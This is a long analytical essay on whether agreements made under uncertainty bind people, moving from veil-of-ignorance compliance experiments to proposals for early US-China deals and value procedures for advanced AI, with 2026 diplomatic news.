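This conclusion goes a little beyond the raw figures. With 54 active players in the unchanged groups and 153 in the reshuffled ones, a gap between 50 and about 42 per cent could easily arise by chance. The evidence on expectations is better. Players in reshuffled groups were less likely to expect others to comply, and players who expected compliance were much more likely to comply themselves. Players reported their expectations after making their choices, so some players may have understated them to excuse their own conduct, although a statistical check gave no sign of this.

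If the finding about newcomers holds up, it matters for people who inherit a rule. Madison inferred that people who grow up under a constitution and do not object have assented to it. A newcomer in Milan had voted for the same rule in another group, which is more than not objecting, but her presence still weakened her new group's confidence that everyone would keep it.

Players' expectations also pose a problem for the idea that an agreement is a promise. In this game, each active player receives whatever she asks for, so another active player's greed does not reduce her payoff. Only the fourth player loses. She therefore has no need to protect herself by asking for more, yet players who expected others to break the rule tended to break it too. When a player's guess about what others would do conflicted with her belief about what they thought right, her choice followed the guess. Brennan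 and Buchanan would say that she had also made her promise to the fourth player, and that he was still relying on it.

### Agreeing and merely imagining

*Distributive Justice in the Lab* (Marcon, Francés-Gómez and Faillo, 2020) tested whether imagining oneself behind a veil of ignorance affects conduct as much as making an actual agreement there. Some participants did the thought experiment individually, and others reached an agreement. Participants produced the money themselves, and the player who divided it could also take what others had earned. Only the actual agreement led people towards a fair principle and produced a significant amount of compliance.

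This fits the distinction between the owner who sold his painting on Monday and the owner whom nobody asked. In the experiment, an imagined agreement gave people little motive to comply. That does not prove Dworkin's argument that such an agreement gives nobody a claim, since a sound argument may fail to move the people who hear it. The result is more of a problem for Rawls's account of stability. He expects people who understand why their institutions are just to develop a desire to comply with them, which he calls a sense of justice, but reflection alone did little to produce one in this experiment.

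Earning the money could have made people less willing to share it, since they could say they deserved it. At the University of Granada, 236 students worked in pairs, turning words into number codes for €0.15 a word. A random draw gave one member of each pair six minutes and the other ten. Before the draw, some pairs agreed on how to divide their earnings. About 58 per cent chose a rule under which each person keeps what they produce in the first six minutes and the two share equally whatever the person with ten minutes produces after that.

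Suppose one student encodes 24 words in her six minutes, while the other has ten minutes and encodes 30 in the first six and 20 in the last four. The rule gives them 34 and 40 words' worth of pay. If each kept what she had produced, they would get 24 and 50, and an equal split would give them 37 each. The rule rewards faster work but not the luck of having more time, whereas the equal split that most groups chose in Milan and Trento rewards neither.

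After the work, each student privately chose a division, and the experimenters applied one of the two choices at random. Of the students who had made an agreement, 60 per cent kept to it. Among those who had agreed on the rule about extra time, 54 per cent kept it after formal bargaining by computer and 68 per cent after five minutes of anonymous chat. Of those who abandoned it, 37 per cent switched to letting each person keep what she had produced. Students who had made an agreement were about 26 percentage points more likely to end up choosing the rule about extra time than students who had made none.

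The Granada and the Milan and Trento experiments compare people who agreed on a rule behind a veil with people who made no agreement. No participants agreed on a rule while knowing their positions, so the experiments cannot show how much of the compliance comes from the veil and how much comes from having agreed to anything. The distinction matters a great deal for Buchanan because he thinks a real agreement can bind people who knew their advantages when they made it.

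The results bear on stability and on the obligation that people feel, but legitimacy is a separate question. Even if all 54 active players in the unchanged groups had kept their rule, that would not show that the fourth player could legitimately have taken five tokens by force from someone who asked for 20. People also keep promises that should not bind them, such as promises made under threat. Half of these active players broke the rule, but that does not show that taking the tokens would have been illegitimate, just as widespread tax evasion does not show that a tax is illegitimate.

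Experiments can still test the factual premises of an argument about legitimacy. Brennan and Buchanan think an agreement binds partly because other people rely on it. Faillo and colleagues found that players who had voted together were 65 percentage points less likely to expect the others to ask for the maximum, so the vote created something like reliance. But the results suggest that such reliance could support only a weak argument outside a laboratory. The stakes were €2.50, the players were students who met once and anonymously, and nearly half of them let down whoever had trusted them.

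### Agreements that protect people who come later

In these games, the person the rule protected had taken part in the vote. *John Rawls and compliance to climate change agreements* (Klaser, Sacconi and Faillo, 2021) examined a rule that protects outsiders. The 141 participants formed groups of three, and each group stood for a generation in a chain of up to five. The first group started with €21 in a common pot, and each member could take up to €7. If the group left at least €6, the experimenters refilled the pot for the next group. Otherwise the chain ended, and all later groups got only their €3 attendance fee.

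Eighty-one participants played without any agreement. The other sixty voted in groups before learning their place in the chain. They chose either to take at most €5 each, which would keep the chain going, or to take more even if that ended it. All 20 groups agreed within two rounds, and 18 chose the €5 limit. Of the 24 people who then had a turn, 19 did what their group had agreed. Yet no chain got beyond its second generation, and people who had voted took slightly more on average (€5.50) than people who had not (€5.30).

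The figure of 19 out of 24 overstates compliance with the limit because it includes the three members of a group that had agreed to end the chain and duly took €7 each. In the seven groups that had agreed on the limit and then had a turn, 16 of 21 people (76 per cent) kept to it. Without any vote, 21 of 30 people (70 per cent) took no more than €5.

In five of those seven groups, a single member ended the chain by taking €7. If each member keeps the limit 76 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and nobody takes less to make up for someone who takes too much, a group of three succeeds 44 per cent of the time. The fifth generation gets its turn only if four groups in a row succeed, which happens about 4 per cent of the time. To raise that to 90 per cent, each person would have to keep the limit more than 99 times in 100. Klaser and colleagues acknowledge that requiring near-perfect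 compliance is a limit of their design. A real rule can usually survive some cheating, but an agreement that a single defector could wreck would also need near-perfect compliance.

They also doubt whether the sense of justice works for people outside the agreement. When group members promise each other to leave something for a fourth party, none of them loses if another breaks the promise, and the person who does lose was not promised anything. The first group also could not gain from its own restraint, because no later group could return the favour.

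Klaser and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wolf and Dron (2020) in which five players each represented one generation. Before they knew their order, the players discussed how to share a common pot and agreed on a rule. They then took turns at the pot, with the first player free to take everything. The result was no fairer than in a version where the players could not communicate, even though every generation had taken part in the agreement.

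Klaser and colleagues object that this is not Rawls's theory, because his parties are all contemporaries. They are right about Rawls, but their objection explains little about compliance. A meeting of everyone a rule affects is closer to what Buchanan asks for, and those who moved first still exploited their position. A likely reason is that they had more to gain. Breaking an equal split in Milan or Trento raised a player's pay by a third, whereas if Wolf and Dron's players had agreed on equal shares, the first could have multiplied hers by five by breaking the agreement.

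### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In the compliance experiments, participants had to carry out the rule themselves. If a computer program carries it out for them, the question is whether they still accept it. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and kept 2,101 after exclusions. Each participant belonged to a group of four that harvested trees, with some members in much richer fields than others, and chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping the group. The assistant could either help whoever was worst off or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those in the richest fields, where the same help produced more.

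One group knew their field when they chose a principle, and the other chose behind the veil. The odds of choosing to help the worst off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil in the first study, and 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5 times as high in the next three. For example, if 40 per cent of informed people chose to help the worst off, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 63 per cent did so behind the veil.

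Two variations make the cause of the veil's effect harder to identify. In most of the studies, participants thought the other three players were human, although they were programs. In the fourth study, the researchers told them the truth, and the veil still had an effect, even though there was nobody else to be fair to. In the fifth, they replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no significant effect. This suggests that the original wording, which mentioned "the players who are most disadvantaged", was partly responsible for the effect. But the fifth study had only 235 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

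Harsanyi would expect people behind a veil to act on their attitude to risk. In the first study, those attitudes explained 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51 per cent. Weidinger and colleagues take this as evidence that the veil makes people think about fairness. The comparison is somewhat biased towards that view, because someone who has just chosen to help the worst off will naturally describe the choice as fair. An experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch, which they cite, independently supports their view. People behind a veil gave the worst off more priority when the choice affected others than when it affected only themselves, which attitudes to risk alone would not explain.

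Participants had only two options, and neither was the average with a guaranteed minimum that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred. Each option resembles a principle that only one of those groups chose. Each participant also chose alone, without making an agreement with anyone, so the studies test whether ignorance makes a person's judgement more impartial but do not test step 3. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers say they studied AI in only one harvesting scenario and would like to see whether the results vary across regions and cultures.

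After the harvest, the experimenters moved each participant to a new random position, told them what it was, and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. The informative responses came from participants who had gained from their principle but would now lose by it. In the first three studies, these participants were more likely to stand by their choice if they had made it behind the veil. The last two studies showed no clear difference.

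In the second study, the effect depended on which principle people had chosen. Of those who chose behind the veil to help the worst off and then moved to a rich field, 66 per cent stood by their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who chose with full information. Of those who chose the largest harvest behind the veil and then moved to a poor field, 29 per cent stood by their choice, compared with 33 per cent of those who chose with full information.

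The people in rich fields mostly accepted that the assistant would help somebody else, while those in poor fields mostly wanted to change the rule. When asked again once they knew their place, about seven in ten of those in poor fields no longer chose the principle they had chosen without knowing it. If choosing in ignorance made people feel committed to whatever they chose, both groups should have stood by their principles. The people in poor fields are closer to Marta, who accepted a rule because it was better on average and then had the accident.

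## The case for early agreements about advanced AI

The participants in these experiments did not know their positions because an experimenter had not yet assigned them. Several writers on artificial intelligence think that governments, companies and ordinary people are now in a similar position, although nobody arranged it, and that it will not last. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider how the world should prepare for superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people at almost every kind of thinking. They point out that nobody is sure when or where superintelligence will arrive, or who will build it. Because most people gain less from extra wealth the more they already have, a scheme that works like insurance, sharing some of the gains with whoever misses out, would improve most people's prospects. They make the same argument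 about power, since most people would rather be certain of running their own lives than have a 10 per cent chance of running ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of running nobody's.

Bostrom and colleagues borrow Rawls's phrase, the veil of ignorance, but the ignorance they describe is real, so their argument is closer to Buchanan and Tullock's. It has the same limit, because some parties can already predict their position. Bostrom and colleagues concede that some places are less likely than others to produce superintelligence. A country with no AI companies can be fairly confident that it will not develop superintelligence first, much as the twenty villagers could predict that they would be outvoted. The uncertainty is greatest among the few governments and firms that might.

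The most detailed case for acting on this uncertainty is Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Forethought is a research organisation that studies what follows artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The paper considers an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up research, including research on AI, and progress becomes extremely fast. Many people who take this prospect seriously want to avoid lock-in, a choice that becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time, until humanity knows more. Forethought accepts that this is a serious concern but argues that waiting can rule out agreements that benefit both sides only while the outcome is uncertain. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but only until lightning strikes the house.

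### Three kinds of deal

The United States and China might agree on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise come to dominate. Once one has pulled far enough ahead, it has little reason to share.

Other deals depend on how large the total will be. Suppose there is an even chance that the economy grows enormously, leaving Annie and Bob with 100 units each, or stays small, leaving them with 10 each. Annie values every unit equally. Bob's utility is logarithmic, so he values this gamble only as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 if the total is large and Annie will pay Bob 8 if it is small. Annie can now expect 66 on average instead of 55, and Bob values his new gamble as much as a guaranteed 35.5. If they waited until they knew the total was small, Annie would have no reason to give Bob 8 units.

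The remaining kind of deal that Forethought describes depends on which moral view proves right. Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, and that if so, each unit of resources will do 100 times as much good as it otherwise would. Ben values resources the same either way. Each will have 50 units whether or not the theory is right. Ben agrees to give Ava all his units if it is right, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it is wrong. His expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4 units, and the good that Ava expects to do, by her own measure, rises from 545 to about 1,040.

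Someone then has to decide whether the theory is right. Forethought suggests that Ava and Ben agree beforehand on an AI model, the wording of a question and a date, and that the deal should lapse if the model reaches no conclusion. The loser would have to accept the model's answer to a question that philosophers have argued about for centuries.

These deals can work even if the parties agree about the odds. Each party gives up something in a future where it matters less to them and gains something in a future where it matters more. That is possible only while either future could still happen, which is why Forethought says that people must make such deals early or never. It defends the deals by arguing that they improve the prospects of everyone involved and harm nobody, setting aside people who are not party to them. This argument relies on the ex ante Pareto principle, which also supported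 the lottery that Nadia lost.

### Two powers and one prize

Forethought gives most attention to a deal between the United States and China. It supposes that without a deal, one of the two countries is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of nearly all future resources. Each country now has 10 units of resources. The winner will have 10,000 and the loser 1. Each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0. If the United States has probability *p* of winning, its expected utility is 4*p* and its certainty equivalent is 10^(4*p*) units. China's certainty equivalent is 10^(4(1 − *p*)) units.

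At even odds, each country has an expected utility of 2 and a certainty equivalent of 100, so both would prefer any guaranteed share above 100 to the race. Giving each country 100 units uses only 200 of the 10,000, and they can divide the other 9,800, which Forethought calls the surplus, in any way they like.

| American chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
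|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Some division is acceptable to all sides unless one country is certain to win, but the United States would accept an even split only if its chance of winning were below about 92.5 per cent. At 99 per cent, it would insist on at least 91 per cent of everything.

The odds will change as research proceeds. Forethought assumes that both countries have the same evidence and interpret it rationally, so today's estimate already allows for what they expect to learn. Later estimates may be higher or lower, but on average they will equal today's. Suppose the odds are even now and news next year will move the American chance to either 90 or 10 per cent. In either case, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016.

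News can also bring the odds closer to even, which raises the surplus. If the American chance is 80 per cent and news is equally likely to move it to 70 or 90, the surplus will go from 8,409 to either 9,353 or 6,016. The average of the two is 7,685, still below 8,409. A graph of the surplus against the odds is an arch, and the midpoint of a straight line between any two points on an arch lies below the curve. Waiting for news therefore lowers the expected surplus, whatever the starting odds.

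The stronger country may still want to wait. If the two always split the surplus equally, then at 80 per cent the United States would get 5,789 units today. Next year it would get either 5,308 or 6,989, a prospect worth 6,091 after allowing for its dislike of risk. China would get 4,211 today, while waiting is worth only 3,759 to it. But waiting is worth 9,850 to the two combined, less than the 10,000 they can divide today. If China offers the United States 6,150 today and keeps 3,850, both do better than by waiting. Forethought concludes more generally that the weaker country can always give the stronger one enough to make an early deal worthwhile.

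The shrinking surplus also seems to overstate the harm of a short delay. The surplus measures how much better a deal is than no deal, and in this example a year's wait lowers it by 724 on average. But if the two countries are sure to reach a deal next year, they will still share all 10,000 units, and the delay leaves them worse off by only about 150, because they dislike not knowing next year's terms. If a year of study would improve the terms by more than that, they should wait. If they wait until one country has won, the other loses almost everything. So the model supports reaching a deal before either country wins more strongly than it supports reaching one now.

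### How much depends on caution and shared odds

These gains come entirely from the two countries' dislike of risk. The same prizes give very different results when the utility function changes.

| Utility | Each country's certainty equivalent at even odds | Surplus at even odds | Most confident each can be and still accept an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of resources | 100 | 9,800 | 92.5% |
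| Square root of resources | 2,550 | 4,900 | 70% |
| Proportional to resources (linear) | 5,000.5 | None | Just under 50% |

A country with linear utility values an even chance of 10,000 units as much as a certain 5,000, so it gains nothing from an even split. Forethought assumes instead that governments care about the order of magnitude of what they control. This seems reasonable for leaders who want security and prosperity, since 5,000 units would provide plenty of both. The assumption is less safe for people with a mission. Forethought describes people who value resources almost linearly because of their impartial moral aims, and a government that wanted to spread its own system as far as possible might value them the same way. If only one of the two countries were like that, a deal would still be possible. That country would refuse anything less than half, but the cautious one would settle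 for as little as 100.

The model also assumes that the countries agree on the odds. With logarithmic utility, no fixed division can satisfy both once each puts its own chance of winning above about 92.5 per cent. At 95 per cent, each would demand 6,310 units, and the total of 12,620 is more than there is to divide. At 80 per cent, each would need only 1,585. The threshold falls to about 70 per cent with square-root utility, and with linear utility any overconfidence on both sides is enough to prevent agreement. Governments keep their most advanced work secret and hear mainly from their own experts, so both could easily be overconfident enough for talks to fail.

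The model's assumption that one country must win matters less. If there is an even chance that neither country pulls ahead and each ends up with 5,000 anyway, each country's certainty equivalent for the race rises from 100 to about 707, but a deal is still far better.

Forethought draws a cautious analogy with Harsanyi. If the parties maximise expected utility, then the more symmetrical their ignorance, the more their agreements will resemble those that maximise welfare. Once they know their positions, the terms will depend on what each could do without a deal. But in the two-power model, the terms depend on this from the start, because both countries know their certainty equivalents, which are what each can expect if the talks fail. At even odds, they might agree on any split from 1 to 99 per cent. If the other country had a 99 per cent chance of winning, China might accept 2 units out of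 10,000 and still be better off than in a race. This is closer to Buchanan's renegotiation test than to either version of the veil. Uncertainty helps by making the countries' threats more equal, but it does not make either country impartial. The winner could tell the loser that the deal had improved both countries' prospects, but not that both had judged it as a rule for anyone, whatever their position.

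### Holding the winner to the deal

Marta's neighbours can enforce the fault rule in court, but no court can make the United States or China keep an agreement. A country that became confident it could take everything by breaking the agreement would have little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, objects that stronger parties have often broken their deals.

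Bostrom's later paper on who should own and control AGI projects, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), gives a close precedent. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would continue to cooperate fully on atomic energy after the war unless both chose to stop. In 1946, after the bomb had been built and used, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off, even though the two countries were close allies and Britain had helped to develop the technology. Britain then had to develop its own weapons at great expense.

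One way Forethought proposes to make a promise hold is for the two countries to grow in step, so that neither gains a decisive lead and each can punish small breaches by the other. For this to work, each must be able to see what the other is doing, no single breach can be enough to win, and both must care about the future. The Cold War treaties limiting nuclear weapons relied on satellites and inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences, so that each superpower stayed vulnerable to the other. Forethought admits that the technology needed for a breakaway might be fairly easy to build in secret.

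Other proposals use AI. Two countries could each hand some decisions to AI systems that the other could inspect, programmed to retaliate in proportion to any breach or to damage their own side if it broke the terms. Or they could jointly build an armed force controlled by AI systems they had both designed. In the past, any force strong enough to police the great powers would have been the greatest prize to capture, but Forethought hopes an AI-controlled one could be tamper-proof. The countries could also merge some functions, as European states did with trade and currency, until neither could easily do without the other.

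Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. Timing is part of the difficulty, because the model supports reaching an agreement while the odds are still fairly even, but several of these mechanisms need AI systems more advanced and trustworthy than those available when the talks begin. Forethought acknowledges that early deals would rely on relatively untested methods of enforcement.

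Bostrom's proposal requires less invention. He would let investors worldwide, including rival governments, buy shares in the companies that build AGI. Under American law, Congress can later override a treaty, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners whose property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue. Although Bostrom does not argue from uncertainty, someone who buys shares in every leading company before it is clear which will succeed gets a stake in the winner, much as a party to a power-sharing deal does. People with no money to invest get very little. One reader objected that the plan would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors who, in that reader's view, had made the world more dangerous. Another commenter replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules. Brennan and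 Buchanan made a similar argument about the owners of taxi licences, although in that case the existing rules allowed the loss.

Courts can enforce deals between individuals, but most of the wealth at stake does not exist yet. If governments auction new resources, such as rights to the energy of other stars, people can put money in escrow now for the winner of the deal to spend at the auction. If governments instead give every citizen an equal claim, today's money will be trivial beside the value of that claim, so people would have to promise part of their future share. Forethought thinks that common-law courts would generally refuse to enforce such promises.

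### Agreeing before knowing enough

Forethought worries most that people will make enormous, irreversible decisions before they are wise enough. Its concern is people who never understood what they were giving up, rather than people who had bad luck, like Nadia. Forethought's historical example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

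One safeguard would be to let people stake only a limited part of their future resources, perhaps 10 per cent. In the two-power model, even small stakes work well. Suppose the two countries promise only that whoever wins will leave the other 1 per cent. The winner then has 9,900 and the loser 100, and at even odds each country's certainty equivalent rises from 100 to 995. A promise of 5 per cent raises it to 2,179. The 1 per cent promise can help even when both countries are extremely overconfident. If each believes it is 99 per cent likely to win, no fixed division can satisfy both, but the promise still raises each one's certainty equivalent from 9,120 to about 9,455. The winner also has much less to gain by breaking a small promise than a large one. As before, these promises don't help countries with linear utility.

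Bostrom and colleagues recommend something similar for a different reason. If one state became so rich that 0.1 per cent of its income could give everybody in the world an excellent life, whether it gave anything would matter much more than whether it gave 1 per cent or 10 per cent. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had already proposed a common good principle, that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. He suggested that companies could promise early to share any profits above an enormous threshold, since a company that thinks it is very unlikely to reach the threshold gives up almost nothing by promising. Companies would give up more by promising as success became more likely, so this too depends on acting early.

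Forethought also proposes making deals easier to cancel. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake. Forethought suggests going further, for example by letting the parties agree that a future AI model may void a deal that was clearly unwise given what they could have known at the time. Whoever judges the deal would have to distinguish a real mistake from disappointment at losing. This would be particularly hard for deals between great powers, because there is only one race against which to judge the original estimate of the odds.

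The countries could also divide only the resources they expect to use within 20 years, and negotiate again before the period ends. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Forethought points out that if one country is stronger by then, the new terms will reflect that, as the seabed agreement of 1994 did. Both countries would also have a reason to race for a better bargaining position as the deadline approached, which might wreck the original deal.

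### Agreeing on a procedure whose results nobody knows

The deals described so far settle who gets what, but people can also agree on a procedure for determining values and leave its results open. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of superintelligence, made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines an AI that works out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then acts where those wishes agree.

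One of Yudkowsky's aims was to give people no motive to fight over how the AI starts out. He says he will delete the adviser's name from any advice to the programmers before reading it, so advisers gain nothing by proposing that they themselves should own the world. He then imagines members of al-Qaeda who are trying to build a superintelligence, fear making a mistake, and ask what they would advise an atheist American programmer to do. They cannot tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he would refuse. The best advice he might take is to rely on what humanity would want if it were wiser. They expect wiser people to embrace Islam, and the programmer does not. Yudkowsky thinks careful projects might not know whether they had anything to fight over, and "as long as we didn't know, we could agree not to care".

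Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, compares it to a dispute between two scientists about the mass of the electron. Neither wants the other's figure programmed into an AI, and neither would accept a number halfway between, but they can agree to program in sound methods of reasoning and let the AI find the answer. Arbital notes that agreeing is easier before the AI has produced an answer. It also suggests that people could agree now on what later developers should do, and set up checks to hold those developers to it.

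Forethought's deals depend on people not knowing who will win, while Yudkowsky's procedure depends on them not knowing what it will produce, and this second kind of ignorance could last longer if nobody looks at the result. He considers letting the programmers look before they start the AI, or appointing a "Last Judge" who could only approve or reject its plan. But he expects even a good future to horrify people today, as the present would horrify many people from 1800, and he worries that seeing it would tempt them to interfere. Similarly, the official had a reason to leave the envelope containing Nadia's name sealed. If an agreement lasts only because people learn what it means too late to object, its stability does not make it legitimate.

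Parties can also reach this kind of agreement because their expectations are incompatible. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) presented the case for early deals on an online forum. A reader there called OscarD proposed that the United States and China build a single superintelligence together. It would act on moral principles that both had agreed on, or reach its own through a process of reflection that both had designed. He fears that two separate powers would bring war, threats and wasteful competition, whereas Forethought hopes that they would compare their systems and trade. He also thinks his version makes agreement easier, because each government presumably believes that honest moral reflection would favour its own values. Agreement on that basis would be what Mongin called spurious unanimity, and if reflection went against one government,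 it could say that it had agreed by mistake.

Another reader, Owen Cotton-Barratt, suspects that wise deals would look quite unlike any that Forethought describes. He suggests settling only the general principles of an exchange now and trusting wiser people to interpret them fairly later. This would reduce the risk of agreeing to bad terms, but the parties would be accepting the judgement of future interpreters without knowing who would appoint them.

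People could easily agree to bad terms without noticing, as a flaw in another procedure shows. Bostrom had proposed settling moral disagreements through an imaginary parliament in which, if the delegates could not agree, one chosen at random would decide everything. According to Arbital, Thomas Cederborg noticed that a malicious minority could exploit this rule. Suppose 1 per cent of people would like to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Without an agreement, the other 99 per cent can expect 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so they would rather hand over the entire future than take the risk. Yudkowsky accepted the objection. Even if people had adopted the rule unanimously, without knowing their own positions, it would have been a disastrous choice.

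Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, considers what principles people would choose for AI behind a veil of ignorance in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He treats this as one of several ways to find principles that are fair to people with different moral beliefs. Weidinger and colleagues put a small version of this question to real people in experiments. Gabriel's hypothetical approach can be used at any time, but it gives the losers no promise to rely on, so it cannot replace the kind of deal that Forethought wants.

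Michael Dickens, replying to the same forum post as OscarD, would rather the United States and China agreed not to build superintelligence until there was a broad consensus on how to make it safe. If they were ready to work together, they could do this first and decide afterwards what it should do. In the two-power model both countries would reject a permanent ban, because at even odds the race is worth 100 units to each, and each has only 10 now. But the model leaves out the possibility that the race destroys them both, which is the main reason for wanting a ban. If the ban held and neither country worked in secret, it might also keep the odds roughly where they are, so that they could negotiate about values later without losing much.

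## Whether early rules for AI values would bind those who later object

Putting off superintelligence, as Dickens proposes, takes a rule, and some people will lose by it. Suppose governments agree to leave open for twenty years the question of whose values the most capable AI systems serve. During those years the systems already in use will go on teaching children and advising officials, and they will follow somebody's principles. The agreement must either name those principles or leave them to the companies that run the systems. It must also say whether the companies, their governments, or voters worldwide may choose when the twenty years are over. A rule of postponement is therefore a value procedure, and someone who objects to it can ask why it binds her.

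Versions of postponement differ mainly in who holds power in the meantime. A mild version would let developers continue but forbid them to build any system that resists later changes to its principles. Power would stay with the developers, some of which publish their models' principles in "constitutions" that they can rewrite alone. A strict version would forbid superintelligence until people had agreed to it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites researchers who argue that building it without the explicit consent of all humanity would be an impermissible imposition. Rost also reports that more than 133,000 people, about one in 60,000, have signed a statement by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calling for international action to prevent uncontrolled development. At that scale of participation, a ban that required everybody's consent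 to lift would last a very long time.

Under the strict version, power would pass to whoever policed the ban and decided which systems counted as superintelligent. A patient who had hoped AI would find a cure for her illness would lose out, as would a government that had expected to win the AI race. Postponement is easier to justify than a final choice because people can still correct a mistake, but its supporters still have to explain why they may enforce it on the patient.

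### Who is uncertain of what

Step 1 of the contract argument holds for a rule about shares of wealth if the choosers cannot foresee who will be rich. For a rule about values, they must also be unable to foresee whose convictions it will favour.

| Party | Uncertain now | Already known | Part in making the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Which of them will lead, and whether a government will take over their systems | That they are among the few who could lead, and what principles they are training into their models | Direct: five American developers signed a White House accord in September 2026 |
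| Their governments | Which country will pull ahead, and who will govern each one in ten years | That they are ahead of nearly every other state, and what their own official doctrines are | Direct: they are negotiating with each other |
| Other states | Whose systems they will depend on, and on what terms | That they are unlikely to lead | Some, through the United Nations and partnerships with a leading power |
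| Ordinary users | Whether AI will make them richer or cost them their jobs | Their religion and morals, and roughly how many people share them | As voters and customers |
| People not yet born | Their whole position, including what they will value | That they will live under whichever rule survives | None |
| AI systems, if they have interests | Whether they have any, and what would harm them | That developers shape what they say they want | None, although some proposals would make them judges or enforcers |

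The developers and the two governments are most directly involved in making the rules, but they are uncertain mainly about where they will stand relative to one another. An American company may not know whether it or a rival will lead, but it can be fairly sure that a farmer in Kenya won't. A rule that such companies make for themselves may therefore be impartial among them and still favour all of them over the farmer.

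American officials are also uncertain of their position at home. The Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and nobody knows who will hold the presidency in 2029. Ginsburg's insurance theory of constitutional courts suggests that a party unsure of keeping power should want limits on what the next president can order AI systems to do. Real uncertainty about future positions is probably more likely here than between Washington and Beijing, but these limits would protect only groups that expect to govern some of the time.

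Most users have no direct say, and their views can differ considerably from the negotiators'. MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI* reports a Politico poll from late September in which two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI could destroy humanity. Of the Trump supporters polled, 44 per cent would have preferred a pause in development, which the president opposes.

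People not yet born raise a difficulty that does not arise for wealth, because their values will depend partly on the AI systems that teach and advise them. If a generation raised with AI tutors endorses the principles its tutors follow, the endorsement may only show that the tutors taught those principles effectively. This doubt is stronger for AI systems themselves. A developer could train a model to approve of any value procedure, so the model's approval would not meet Simmons's requirement that consent be voluntary.

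### How things stood in late 2026

President Trump has spoken about AI as though he already knew his country's position. On 26 September he said he would rather not combine American and Chinese efforts, and *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later he told an audience in Washington that "there is nobody in third place". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes him as expecting "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place.

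This is close to the assumption behind Forethought's two-power model, in which one country ends up with nearly everything, though Trump thinks he knows which country that will be. But Asia Times reports claims in Chinese state media that Washington asked for talks on AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Public boasts may not match private estimates, but if they do, the two sides may be too confident to agree on a division, which is a known way for the model's deal to fail.

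The lead is hard to measure from such statements because the people who make them have a stake in the answer. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence was the H200, a second-tier chip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Few people dispute that most of the leading developers are in two countries, whatever the gap between the two.

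The US and Chinese governments have begun talks on AI. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it covers "risks and benefits" and that the two sides will also set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Bessent described the aims of the talks before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* summarises them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up the warning channel.

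According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also used the trip to oppose global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

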